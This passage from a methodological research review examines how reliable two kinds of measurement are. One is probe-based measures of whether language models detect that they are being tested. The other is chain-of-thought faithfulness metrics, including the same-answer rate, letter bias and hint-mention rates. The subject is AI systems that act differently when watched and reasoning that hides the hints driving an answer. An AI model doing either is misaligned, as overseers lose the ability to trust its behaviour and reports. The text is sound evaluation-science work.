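Noël recommends about nine pairs of framings, a number found by setting the reliability to 0.80 and solving for *k*, assuming that the models differ as much as the published scores suggest. Manek's scores for the four Qwen2.5 models span 0.102 AUROC, but the same models' scores span only 0.023 when averaged over Noël's 36 pairs.

Nine pairs is best treated as a minimum. If the differences are as small as Noël measured, then by the figures above nine pairs would give a reliability of about 0.16 even with unlimited items, and reaching 0.80 would take nearly 190 pairs. On OLMo-2, where the models differ more consistently, the formula gives ten pairs without assuming anything about published scores. A stricter calculation for Qwen2.5, which treats test framings and ordinary framings as separate facets, gives 56 test framings.

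Reliability can be low because the instrument is bad or because the models barely differ. If the models barely differ, no number of prompts will produce a dependable ranking, and the useful result would be an upper limit on how steep the trend could be.

### Settings that papers do not state

Reproducing the published scores requires several choices that the papers don't always specify, such as which layers to consider when picking the best one, whether to leave out blank tokens, whether to shorten long prompts, and which characters mark the end of a line. Noël ran 12 versions of the analysis, judging all of them consistent with the published description. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single component. During the project, changing only the line-ending characters reversed the sign of one of Noël's main results. The 27.5% depends on which 12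 versions Noël included, so it is not an estimate of how much results differ between research groups.

Nguyen and colleagues instructed the model to guess whether a text came from testing or deployment while they built the direction, but not while they scored the test items. Chaudhary and colleagues gave the instruction both times. *Hidden Evaluation Awareness*, a blog post that points out this difference, tests all four combinations on Gemma 3 models. Giving the instruction while building the direction lowered the AUROC of the 1-billion-parameter model and substantially raised that of the 4-billion-parameter model, so this setting can change the slope of the scaling trend.

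Chaudhary and colleagues themselves found that the best AUROC of GPT-OSS-20B also varied substantially with its chat template, the set of markers that identify who is speaking. They used the default template, which gave the highest score.

### What the test items have in common

The 400 test items also differ in format, since those labelled as tests are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the others are real requests from users. Noël trained a classifier using only which words each item contains, and it separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993. Words like "choice" and "choices" predicted a test, while "write" and "message" predicted ordinary use. This doesn't prove that the probes rely on the same cues, because the classifier was trained on the labels of the test items and the probes were not. But any direction that responds to the multiple-choice format could score well without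 detecting evaluation awareness.

To measure how high a meaningless direction can score, Noël adapted the idea of a control task, keeping the questions the same but swapping the "test" and "ordinary" labels in a random selection of them. The resulting directions scored 70–116% of Manek's published values for the four Qwen2.5 models. Manek's released code contains two ways of presenting the questions and doesn't record which one produced the results. One model clearly beat the meaningless directions with one presentation and two other models did with the other, but none did with both.

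Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested the effect of format on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A language model rewrote ordinary user requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. A probe trained in a common way, on benchmark questions and chat messages, classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests, and none of the conversational prompts that stood in for informal tests. When the training data included both formats for both tests and ordinary requests, the probe classified all the conversational prompts as tests, and only 7.2% of the rewritten requests.

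*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes this as recovering a genuine signal about context. But the second probe may instead have learned to recognise where the prompts came from, because each group still had its own source. The conversational tests all came from one collection of dialogues, and a language model had written all the reformatted requests.

A format cue can create a trend only if its strength varies with model size. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, report that small models depend on format more than larger ones. They asked six models whether prompts came from a test and why they thought so. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned formatting or artificial-looking details. This fell to about 60% in models with 12 to 14 billion, which more often recognised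 a benchmark or reasoned about the purpose of the prompt. If these explanations are accurate, the probe may pick up different things in small and large models, but Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge that a model's stated reasons may not match how it reached its answer.

### What remains of the two trends

Chaudhary and colleagues' trend remained after the one correction Noël could apply, which was to subtract the boost from picking the best of many layers. That boost barely grows with model size in Chaudhary and colleagues' data, so subtracting it lowers the correlation only from 0.600 to 0.561. Noël did not test other prompt wordings on those 15 models, which would have required running models of up to 70 billion parameters.

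The data behind this trend also have an unresolved discrepancy, because in two of the released files the rows and columns for layers and test items are swapped relative to the rest. Analysing the files as they stand reproduces the published figure, but the sign of the trend depends on which arrangement is right. Noël takes no position on which is right and has contacted the authors.

Noël's evidence is also limited, because the main variance figures rest on four models from one series. On Qwen3 and OLMo-2, the reliability of a single pair of framings was between 0.05 and 0.26, higher than on Qwen2.5 but still far below 0.80. Noël also designed the 36 pairs instead of collecting prompts that researchers use, and a less varied set might have had a smaller effect. Each of Noël's directions comes from one wording repeated around many tasks, whereas the published directions come from about 200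 differently worded questions, and averaging over those questions already removes some of the effect of wording. Directions built from two halves of the questions have a cosine similarity of 0.93, although all the questions share one format.

Noël's experiment shows that wording can reverse a trend, so a trend from a single wording is unreliable. Noël also attributes the disagreement between the two published trends to the prompts, but the evidence doesn't establish this. Both groups built their directions from the same questions and used the same 400 test items, but they studied different models and may have processed the prompts differently.

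Neither group appears to have published a reply. Singh and Chaudhary's paper came out a month after Noël's and repeats the claim that evaluation awareness scales predictably. Its discussion of earlier work doesn't mention Manek or Noël.

Behavioural tests suggest that some real trend may exist even if these probes can't measure it reliably. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which were which. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones. For Anthropic, the AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.89. This is a trend across releases, which differ in training as well as size. Li and colleagues also found that questions that worked well for one model could do little better than chance on another, so they used a fifth of the data to choose up to five questions for each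 model separately.

### Choosing the prompts

Before writing alternative prompts, a researcher must decide which changes leave the measured property unchanged. Kishore advises fixing the content first, then varying only irrelevant features such as order and format, and asking two experts to confirm that the versions are equivalent. Versions that change the meaning exaggerate the error, while near-copies understate it. Equivalence is hard to judge for evaluation awareness because a model might reasonably represent a safety trial and a public leaderboard differently, even though both are tests. Some of the variation Noël found may reflect such differences.

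The researcher should then pair every test framing with every ordinary framing, run each pair at every model size, and calculate a slope for each pair. It's best to report every slope, since an average would hide a mixture of rising and falling trends. Pairs that share a framing are not independent, and treating Noël's 36 pairs as if they were would raise the estimated reliability of the full design from 0.257 to 0.629.

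If nearly all the slopes have the same sign, the choice among those wordings is unlikely to explain the trend. If the signs are mixed, adding test items won't settle the question. Researchers can vary the analysis settings in the same way, which takes a modest amount of compute. Noël's main experiments on ten small models took about six hours on one consumer graphics card.

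## Checking whether a faithfulness score is tracking accuracy

A faithfulness score can track another quantity that grows with model size, usually accuracy, however the prompts are worded. The next check is to compare each model's faithfulness score with its accuracy, both with and without chain of thought. This matters most for the same-answer rate, the metric behind the best-known claim about faithfulness and size, that larger models mostly reason less faithfully.

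### How the same-answer rate became the measure

Lanham and colleagues did most of their work on one 175-billion-parameter model. They gave it eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 chains of thought per question, averaging four sentences each. They then ran the truncation and added-mistake tests described in the background section and recorded how often the model kept its original answer. They summarised each test as an area over a curve, which is roughly the average share of answers that changed. A higher value means the model depended more on its chain of thought.

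| Task | Accuracy without chain of thought | Accuracy with it | Truncation score | Added-mistake score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
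| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Lanham and colleagues found little connection between these scores and how much the reasoning improved accuracy. On LogiQA, for example, reasoning added only one percentage point, yet the model depended on it more than it did on any other task except AQuA. But the scores closely follow accuracy itself. Across the eight tasks, the truncation score has a correlation of −0.94 with accuracy without a chain of thought. This may be because, as Lanham and colleagues suggested, a model relies most on its reasoning when it can't do the task without it.

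The same-answer rate replaced both tests in the comparison across model sizes, because running the full tests on every model would have taken too much compute. The stated justification is that the rate predicts both tests' results well, including the order of the tasks. That order comes from the 175-billion-parameter model, so it supports using the rate to compare tasks at one size, but it doesn't show that the rate means the same thing at every size. Any measure that followed accuracy would also have put the tasks in roughly this order.

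The scaling study covered models from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. The 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the largest model on seven of the eight tasks, and more often than any other model on six, all except AQuA and LogiQA. A plot of the same-answer rate against size is therefore V-shaped, with the most faithful reasoning apparently at 13 billion parameters. Lanham and colleagues suspected that the smaller models couldn't yet use a chain of thought, since it barely improved their accuracy, while the larger ones often didn't need it.

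They tested this explanation on addition problems, where they could control the difficulty. Each problem had 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits, and the model had to write out the sum instead of choosing an option. They left out the two smallest models, which didn't reliably answer with a whole number. The same-answer rate rose with model size on every version of the task, and at each size it was higher on easier problems.

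These results fit the explanation, but accuracy alone would also produce them. Two wrong sums rarely match, so on free-response problems the same-answer rate is close to the share of problems the model gets right both times. If a model is nearly always right with a chain of thought, the rate is almost the same as its accuracy without one. A model that can't add gets two different wrong sums, so its rate is near zero, which counts as very faithful reasoning. On multiple-choice questions, an equally incapable model can have a rate near 100%.

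Lanham and colleagues say they don't know whether their tests cover every way reasoning can be unfaithful, or how much weight each test deserves. They also note that their models had been trained on human ratings to act as assistants, and that models trained only to continue text might depend more on what they have already written.

### Small models and their favourite letters

*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) repeated the scaling study on three series of open models. The first was six Pythia models, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, further trained on human preferences. The second was the chat version of Llama 2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The third combined FLAN-T5 with the related FLAN-UL2. The paper used the same eight tasks and largely the same prompts, and defined unfaithfulness as the same-answer rate.

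The Pythia models showed a similar V shape, but its lowest point was at about 1 billion parameters instead of 13 billion. In Llama 2, the rate rose from the smallest model onward. FLAN-T5 showed no clear trend, and its published figures should be read with caution because several model sizes have identical results, to two decimal places, on the two ARC tasks.

The researchers then ran the test again with the answer options ordered differently in the two conditions. The table gives their results on ARC-Challenge, where most questions have four options and guessing gets about 25% right. The accuracy figures are for the original order.

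| Model | Accuracy with chain of thought | Same-answer rate, original order | Same-answer rate, options reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70 million | 24.0% | 99.6% | 23.0% |
| Pythia 160 million | 24.0% | 82.3% | 22.8% |
| Pythia 410 million | 22.9% | 89.3% | 24.6% |
| Pythia 1 billion | 28.0% | 35.6% | 22.8% |
| Pythia 1.4 billion | 27.1% | 16.5% | 25.0% |
| Pythia 2.8 billion | 25.8% | 33.6% | 22.0% |
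| Llama 2 7 billion | 58.4% | 66.6% | 52.1% |
| Llama 2 13 billion | 67.0% | 70.9% | 62.5% |
| Llama 2 70 billion | 76.6% | 76.4% | 75.2% |

The smallest Pythia model almost always gave the same answer with and without reasoning, but not when the answer options were reordered. This is due to letter bias, a tendency to choose a particular letter regardless of the option it stands for. Bentham and colleagues' slides illustrate this with the question about the Huhulians and their televisions. A model picks D when D is 7.2%, the right answer, and still picks D when the options are reordered and D becomes 4.67%. In the original order, such a model seems to have settled on an answer before reasoning, although it may not have processed the question at all.

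Letter bias may also explain the bottom of the V. The 1.4-billion-parameter model's same-answer rate of 16.5% is lower than the 25% expected from two random guesses. This can happen if a model favours one letter without a chain of thought and another with it. Results on TruthfulQA support this explanation. In that dataset's original order, A is always right, so a model's accuracy is how often it picks A. The smallest Pythia model picked A on 100% of questions without a chain of thought and 98% with one. The 1-billion-parameter model picked A on 10% without and 61% with, and its same-answer rate was 14%. Adding the chain of thought mostly changed which letter this model preferred, but the low same-answer rate makes its reasoning look highly faithful.

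Reordering the options brings all six Pythia models to between 22% and 25%, and the V disappears, as expected since none of them does much better than guessing on this task. In Llama 2, however, reordering makes the trend steeper. The smallest model loses more than 14 percentage points and the largest about one, so the rise from 7 to 70 billion parameters grows from 10 points to 23. Letter bias explains the left side of the V in these models but not the right side.

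Anthropic never released the models that Lanham and colleagues tested, so nobody outside the company can check whether letter bias also produced the left side of their V. Bentham and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller models may not have had this bias.

### A correction that depends on accuracy

If an answer changes when the options are reordered, the cause could be the new order or the chain of thought. Bentham and colleagues nevertheless used reordering as their main correction in the first version of the paper. They reported that the reordered same-answer rate was closely related to accuracy, with an R² of 0.91. R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relation with another accounts for. In the final version, the same comparison has an R² of 0.86 and is in an appendix.

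The final version's main correction uses a second measurement, taken entirely without a chain of thought. The model answers each question twice, with its options in two different orders:

*N* = share of questions on which the model picks the same letter in both orders

normalised unfaithfulness = same-answer rate / *N*

This correction raised the metric's R² with accuracy from 0.025 to 0.74. Bentham and colleagues conclude that such a close link makes the metric doubtful as a measure of faithfulness.

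But the formula alone can link the score to accuracy. The four hypothetical models below answer four-option multiple-choice questions without using their chains of thought.

| Invented model | Accuracy | Same-answer rate | *N* | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Guesses at random | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Knows half the answers, guesses the rest | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
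| Always right | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 4 |

A model that always answers correctly picks the same letter after the options are shuffled only when the correct option stays in place, which happens one time in four. A model that always picks A has an *N* of 1. Models with less letter bias therefore have their scores divided by a smaller number. In this table the normalised score is exactly four times the accuracy, so R² between them is 1, even though none of the four models' answers depend on their reasoning.

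This seems to affect real models, since Bentham and colleagues found that larger models pick the same letter less often after reordering. Their printed formula also doesn't quite fit their description of the results. *N* can't be greater than 1, so dividing by it can never lower a score, yet they write that the small models' high scores become low. They may mean low compared with the larger models, whose scores rise, or they may have computed the plotted scores in a way the formula doesn't show. The instructions for the released code, utahnlp's *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, cover how to run the three orderings but not a normalisation step. The R² of 0.74 is therefore weak evidence that the same-answer rate tracks accuracy.

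The published tables contain better evidence in the uncorrected same-answer rates. The R² of 0.025 comes from pooling capable models with small ones that have chance-level accuracy and same-answer rates near 100%. For Llama 2 alone, the R² between the uncorrected same-answer rate and accuracy with a chain of thought is about 0.90, across three model sizes and seven tasks with the answer choices in their original order. TruthfulQA is left out because its right answer is always A. The 21 points aren't independent, since the same models and tasks recur, but the normalisation clearly didn't create the link.

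### How accuracy limits the same-answer rate

Part of this link is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a model is right on a share *a* of the questions without a chain of thought and a share *b* with one. It is wrong on 1 − *a* of them the first time and 1 − *b* the second time. Even if these are entirely different questions, it is right both times on at least *a* + *b* − 1 of them. Two right answers to the same question are the same answer, so

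same-answer rate ≥ *a* + *b* − 1

The model must have changed its answer on a share of the questions at least as large as the difference between the two accuracies, *a* and *b*, so the rate also can't be higher than 1 minus that difference.

On ARC-Easy, Lanham and colleagues' largest model was right 96% of the time both with and without chain-of-thought reasoning. Its same-answer rate therefore had to be at least 92%, which means reasoning could have changed at most 8% of its answers. On AQuA, it was right 28% of the time without reasoning and 43% with it. At least 15% of its answers therefore had to change, and all of them could have. Reasoning changed more than 60% of its AQuA answers, so the model could not have looked as faithful on ARC-Easy, however it used its chain of thought.

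The lower limit rises with model size in Llama 2. On ARC-Challenge in the original order, it is 16%, 30% and 53% for the 7B, 13B and 70B models. The actual rates of 66.6%, 70.9% and 76.4% are well above these limits, so the limits alone don't determine the trend. But two answers from an accurate model will also often agree by chance, which adds to the effect.

### Correcting for chance agreement

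The background section calculated how often two independent answers agree if wrong answers are spread evenly over the other options. With accuracies *a* and *b* and *k* options per question, the formula is

chance agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)/(*k* − 1)

As with the null baseline for similarity metrics, one can subtract this chance level and divide by the room that is left:

corrected agreement = (same-answer rate − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

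The result is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Statisticians use a similar formula, Cohen's kappa, to measure how well two human raters agree. The figures below are for Llama 2 on ARC-Challenge, calculated from the accuracies and same-answer rates that Bentham and colleagues published. The calculation is only an illustration and isn't in their paper.

| Llama 2 size | Same-answer rate, original order | Chance agreement | Corrected agreement | Corrected agreement, options reordered |
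|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 66.6% | 39.5% | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| 13 billion | 70.9% | 46.5% | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 70 billion | 76.4% | 60.6% | 0.40 | 0.36 |

In the original order, the rise of 10 percentage points becomes a slight fall after correction, about as large as its standard error. Averaged over the seven tasks other than TruthfulQA, the uncorrected rate also rises, from 59% to 62% and then 66%, while the corrected agreement is 0.38 for the first two models and 0.36 for the largest.

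With the options reordered, however, the corrected agreement still rises, from 0.24 to 0.36 on ARC-Challenge and from 0.23 to 0.28 on average over the seven tasks. In the original order, letter bias had hidden this rise by increasing agreement, especially for the smaller models. The direction of the corrected trend therefore depends on whether one also removes letter bias.

The calculation has other weaknesses. The three models answered different numbers of ARC-Challenge questions, from 697 to 1,172. Bentham and colleagues also ran the largest model with its weights compressed to 4 bits each, which may have changed some of its answers.

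The most serious problem is the assumption of independence. Some questions are easier than others, and a model that gets an easy question right once will probably get it right again. Suppose a model always answers a share *g* of the questions correctly and picks at random among four options on the rest. Its accuracy on each run is *g* + (1 − *g*)/4. Its answers on two runs always agree on the first group of questions and agree a quarter of the time on the rest, so its same-answer rate equals its accuracy.

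Llama 2 comes close to this when the options are reordered. On ARC-Challenge with reordered options, the three sizes have same-answer rates of 52.1%, 62.5% and 75.2%, and their accuracies with a chain of thought are 54.4%, 65.4% and 77.0%. The Pythia models also fit this pattern, with both figures near 25%. This would explain why accuracy and the reordered rate are so closely related.

If a model either knows the answer or guesses, its corrected agreement is *g*/(1 + *g*), which rises as the model learns more. Estimating *g* from Llama 2's accuracies gives predictions of 0.28, 0.35 and 0.41. The observed values of 0.24, 0.30 and 0.36 are slightly lower but rise by about the same amount. So the trend that remains after correcting for chance and removing letter bias is about what we would expect from accuracy alone.

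In this simple account, reasoning has no effect on the answers at any size, and the same-answer rate rises because larger models know more. A study that used the rate as its measure would report that large models ignore their reasoning more than small ones, although all of them ignore it completely. Llama 2 may not work this way, since other combinations of knowledge and reasoning could produce the same figures. But chain of thought changed its accuracy on ARC-Challenge in the original order by only 0.8 points at 7 billion parameters, 3.6 at 13 billion and −0.1 at 70 billion, so there may have been little use of reasoning to detect.

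### Relying on reasoning and describing it

A measure can be closely linked with accuracy and still be valid. Lanham and colleagues expected larger models to have higher same-answer rates because they can often answer without writing anything down. A model that can multiply 30% by 24% in one step doesn't need the written calculation, and a good measure of reliance should show this. In that case, accuracy without a chain of thought partly causes the trend, and subtracting its effect would remove a real change in the models. Whether to control for accuracy therefore depends on what the trend is supposed to show.

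The addition results are good evidence for this view. When a small model fails at a sum without a chain of thought and gets it right with one, the written steps must have helped in some way. Lanham and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that models simply benefit from the extra computation that comes with a longer text, because replacing the reasoning with strings of dots didn't improve accuracy on the multiple-choice tasks. Larger models plausibly rely less on written steps for problems of a given difficulty, since they can solve more of them unaided.

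This is a claim about reliance, which is whether the text affects the answer. Faithfulness is whether the text accurately describes how the model reached the answer, and either can hold without the other. A model might add 17 and 25 internally by adding the tens and the units separately, then write down those steps. Deleting the text would not change the answer, but the explanation would be accurate. Another model might depend heavily on its written reasoning while leaving out something that influenced the answer, such as a hint in the question. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning produced after the conclusion may still be faithful, and that reasoning the model depends on may not be.

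A high same-answer rate in a capable model means that removing the text seldom changes the answer, so the answer gives little evidence that the model used the text. This is a narrower conclusion than people usually draw, because it doesn't imply that the text is misleading. Bentham and colleagues similarly ask in their slides whether large models' reasoning is really less faithful or whether current methods can't find the evidence.

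For someone monitoring a model, reliance can be the more useful property. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* suggests treating a chain of thought less as a story about the model's reasoning and more as a scratchpad for tasks that need planning or working memory. On this view, a low same-answer rate on hard tasks is reassuring, and a high rate on easy questions is little concern. The addition results suggest that even a large model will need its scratchpad once the problems are hard enough.

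Bentham and colleagues propose a more direct test of faithfulness. They suspect that capable models store the contents of their reasoning steps in their weights and can use this information without writing out the steps. Researchers could find the weights involved in each step, alter them, and see whether the answer changes more than when they alter random weights. If it does, the model was probably using the step even though deleting its text had no effect.

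Researchers have since developed a related measure that checks whether a model still gives the same answer after unlearning the content of its reasoning. This measure needs its own null baseline. In *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026) ran control tasks in which models unlearned irrelevant knowledge or reasoning with its words shuffled, and these also produced substantial faithfulness scores. Anyone comparing such scores across model sizes would have to run these controls at every size, because unlearning may damage some models more easily than others.

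### Separating size from accuracy

A study that reports a same-answer rate should give every model's accuracy with and without a chain of thought, and the lowest and highest same-answer rates those accuracies allow. If that range is narrow, as on ARC-Easy, the task can't show much about how the models use their reasoning. Checking how often each model picks each letter is also useful, because if a model chooses A on 95% of questions, its score isn't evidence about its reasoning.

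Researchers can separate letter bias from the effect of reasoning by running each question four times, with the answer choices in two orders, each with and without a chain of thought. Suppose a model gives the same answer to 70% of questions when only the order changes, and to 66% when a chain of thought is also added. The reasoning then accounts for only about 4 points of the disagreement. This answers Bentham and colleagues' objection to reordering, because the first comparison measures the effect of the new order alone.

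Random sampling needs a similar control. Both groups of researchers generated chains of thought with some randomness, so a second chain might have led to a different answer. If two sampled chains lead to the same answer 80% of the time, and the answer stays the same 78% of the time without any chain, then removing the chain changes the answer only slightly more often than resampling it does. The resampling baseline may well change with model size, since a model that assigns more probability to one answer will repeat it more often.

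The most direct way to remove the effect of accuracy is to compare models where they are equally accurate. Researchers can do this by giving larger models harder problems, such as longer sums, or by comparing a large model early in training with a fully trained small one. Bentham and colleagues' tables contain one rough match. With the answer options in their original order, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 was right on ARC-Easy 75% of the time without a chain of thought and 73% with one. The 70-billion-parameter model was right on ARC-Challenge 77% of the time in both conditions. Their same-answer rates were almost identical, at 75.9% and 76.4%, despite the tenfold difference in size. With the options reordered, the same-answer rates were further apart, at 67.3% and 75.2%, but so were the accuracies. This is only one pair of results, and the two sets of questions differ in more than difficulty.

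Finally, researchers can use tests that work even when a model can answer correctly without a chain of thought. The same-answer rate has a lower limit because a good chain of thought usually leads an accurate model to the answer it would have given anyway. A chain with a mistake in it can lead the model to a wrong answer, so high accuracy under ordinary conditions doesn't limit how many answers can change. In Lanham and colleagues' results, the added-mistake score was higher than the truncation score on all eight tasks, including ARC-Easy, where it was 0.07 against 0.02.

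They did not run this test across model sizes, and it is also ambiguous. A capable model may notice the mistake and correct it, so its answer stays the same even though it was paying attention to the text. If larger models correct more mistakes, they will again look less faithful. Researchers would have to read the continued reasoning and count these corrections separately from cases where the model repeats the mistake and then gives its original answer anyway.

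## Checking the judge and the cases that enter a faithfulness rate

Many faithfulness scores depend on a human or machine judge deciding from the chain of thought whether the model acknowledged an influence on its answer. The judge may read one model's text more accurately than another's, and the cases it judges may also differ between models. The next check is to vary the judge and how the cases are selected. This matters most for the hint test, which measures how often a model mentions a hint that changed its answer.

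### How the hint test works

Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) illustrates it with a question about which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. Without a hint, the model correctly picks the Mississippian culture. When the researchers add that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is Hohokam, the model switches to Hohokam. A second language model, the judge, decides whether the chain of thought presents the professor's opinion as a reason for the switch. The mention rate is the share of switched answers for which the judge answers yes.

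In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before answering. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they found mention rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young ran a similar test with 498 multiple-choice questions on 12 open models from nine families. The hints included a professor's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen this answer before, an answer key in the question's metadata, a note about what the automatic grader expected, and an answer obtained through unauthorised access. These five hints changed the model's answer to the suggested option in 10,276 cases.

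### Three judges for the same text

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) scores all 10,276 cases in three ways.

| Judge | Mention rate |
|---|---|
| 38 keyword patterns, such as "the professor suggested" | 74.4% |
| The same patterns, then a vote by three language models on cases without a match | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, judging whether the hint was a reason for the answer | 69.7% |

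The keyword patterns match any mention of the hint, while Sonnet checks whether the model says it relied on the hint. Suppose a hint gives C as the answer, and the model writes, "The answer key lists C. Halving the volume doubles the pressure, which is also C." The keyword judge accepts this response because it mentions the key. A strict judge rejects it because the model presents its own calculation as the reason. Both would accept the response if the model had written, "I get A, but the key lists C, so I'll choose C."

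Young considers both readings defensible. The strict reading is reasonable because in every case in the set, the model gave a different answer without the hint, so an explanation that credits only the calculation is probably misleading. But a bare mention of the hint might be enough for someone monitoring the model, because it would prompt a closer look.

The judges disagreed most about the hint that gives a professor's opinion. Keywords plus the panel found an acknowledgement in 97% of these cases, and Sonnet found one in 54%. In 883 cases only keywords plus the panel found one, and in 2 cases only Sonnet did. Two judges with these rates would agree 54% of the time by chance, and these two agreed 56.5% of the time, so Cohen's kappa is only 0.06. Kappa was highest, at 0.42, for the hint about the grader.

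Some of the disagreement may come from how much text each judge received. The panel received only the first 4,000 characters of each chain of thought, very roughly 1,000 tokens, while the median chain from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model was 3,818 tokens long. If larger models in some series write longer chains, a cut-off like this could lower their measured mention rates even if they mention hints just as often. The measured rate also depends on whether the judge reads the reasoning or the final answer shown to the user. Using a rough keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

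No human labelled these cases, so nobody knows which judge is most accurate. The keyword judge's published figures are also inconsistent, since its rates for the five hints imply an overall rate of about 82%, not 74.4%. The other two judges' figures are consistent.

### What the choice of judge does to a trend

A judge that was equally generous to every model would shift all the scores without changing a trend. Chua and Evans report that in early experiments, rewording the judge's instructions changed all models' rates by similar amounts. Young's judges differ more fundamentally and rank the models differently. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first with keywords and the panel, at 98.9%, and seventh with Sonnet, at 68.3%. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1 moves from ninth to third. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.90. *Lie to Me* describes the relative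 rankings as stable across the two judges, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

The choice of judge can also reverse the direction of a size comparison. The two OLMo models come closest to a model series in the study, although they belong to slightly different releases. With Sonnet as the judge, the mention rate rises from 56.9% for the 7-billion-parameter model to 81.0% for the 32-billion-parameter one, but with keywords and the panel, it falls from 80.2% to 71.9%.

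Young also plotted Sonnet's mention rates against model size, measured in active parameters, and found no strong relationship (R² = 0.07). Many of the 12 models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-R1, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion. Plotting the same rates against total parameters gives an R² of about 0.55 for the 11 models whose size is public, with the mention rate rising by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. This calculation isn't in Young's paper, and it is weak evidence that size improves faithfulness, because the five largest models are all mixtures of experts and mostly come from different developers.

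Across twelve models from nine families, active size is a poor guide to which model mentions hints more often. For example, the rates of two models with 32 billion parameters differ by 25 points. This comparison can't rule out an effect of size when training stays the same. Even when size is measured by active parameters, the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from a fall of about 13 points per tenfold increase to a rise of about 29. Testing for a trend would require models of several sizes from one series.

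### Which questions pass the filter

The mention rate counts only the questions on which the hint worked, and these differ from model to model. In Young's study, hints changed the answer on between 20% and 45% of attempts, depending on the model. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, publish the counts for two Llama models on the same 500 school-science questions. The black-square hint marks the right answer in some worked examples and then the suggested option in the real question.

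| Hint | Switched answers, 3 billion parameters | Of these, hint mentioned | Switched answers, 70 billion parameters | Of these, hint mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 54 | 0 | 174 | 54 |
| Answer in metadata | 36 | 0 | 488 | 17 |
| Black squares | 39 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The metadata hint moved the larger model on nearly every question and the smaller one on only 7% of them. The black squares had the opposite pattern and left six cases for the larger model. A comparison of mention rates between these models therefore compares their behaviour on largely different questions. The smaller samples also give imprecise estimates, since zero mentions in 36 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%.

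The filter can create a trend by itself. Suppose two models take a test with 500 easy and 500 hard questions. Both mention the hint in 80% of switched cases on easy questions, because giving up an obvious answer requires an explanation, and in 30% on hard questions.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions: switched answers | 200 | 20 |
| Easy questions: hint mentioned | 160 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
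| Hard questions: switched answers | 200 | 180 |
| Hard questions: hint mentioned | 60 (30%) | 54 (30%) |
| Overall mention rate | 55% | 35% |

The large model seems much less faithful because it resists the hint on easy questions, where both models would usually have mentioned it. If models mentioned hints more often on hard questions than on easy ones, the large model would seem more faithful instead. Averaging the rates for easy and hard questions with equal weight gives 55% for both models. The same problem arises when researchers pool different hints, because Sonnet mentioned the unauthorised answer 79% of the time and the claim about an earlier choice only 36% of the time. A model that responds mostly to the second kind of hint will have a low overall rate.

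Some answers also switch by chance. Chua and Evans found that models changed their answers about 1–5% of the time without any cue, compared with 10–30% for most cues on reasoning models. Suppose 3% of all answers switch to the suggested option by chance, and the hint brings the total to 30% for a small model and 10% for a large one. Chance then accounts for a tenth of the small model's cases and three tenths of the large model's. If both models always mention a hint that influenced them and never mention one that didn't, their faithfulness rates will be 90% and 70%, and the large model will look less faithful because it is harder to mislead.

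Researchers sometimes narrow the cases further to make sure that the hint caused the change. *CRoS* (2026), which proposes a way to train more faithful reasoning, tests models only on questions they first answered correctly, with hints that suggest a wrong answer. The questions are open-ended, so models rarely reach the suggested answer by guessing. This makes each case more convincing, but a stronger model answers more questions correctly, so it is tested on harder ones too. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) treats a similar filter on correct answers as selection bias and derives a formula for the size of the bias.

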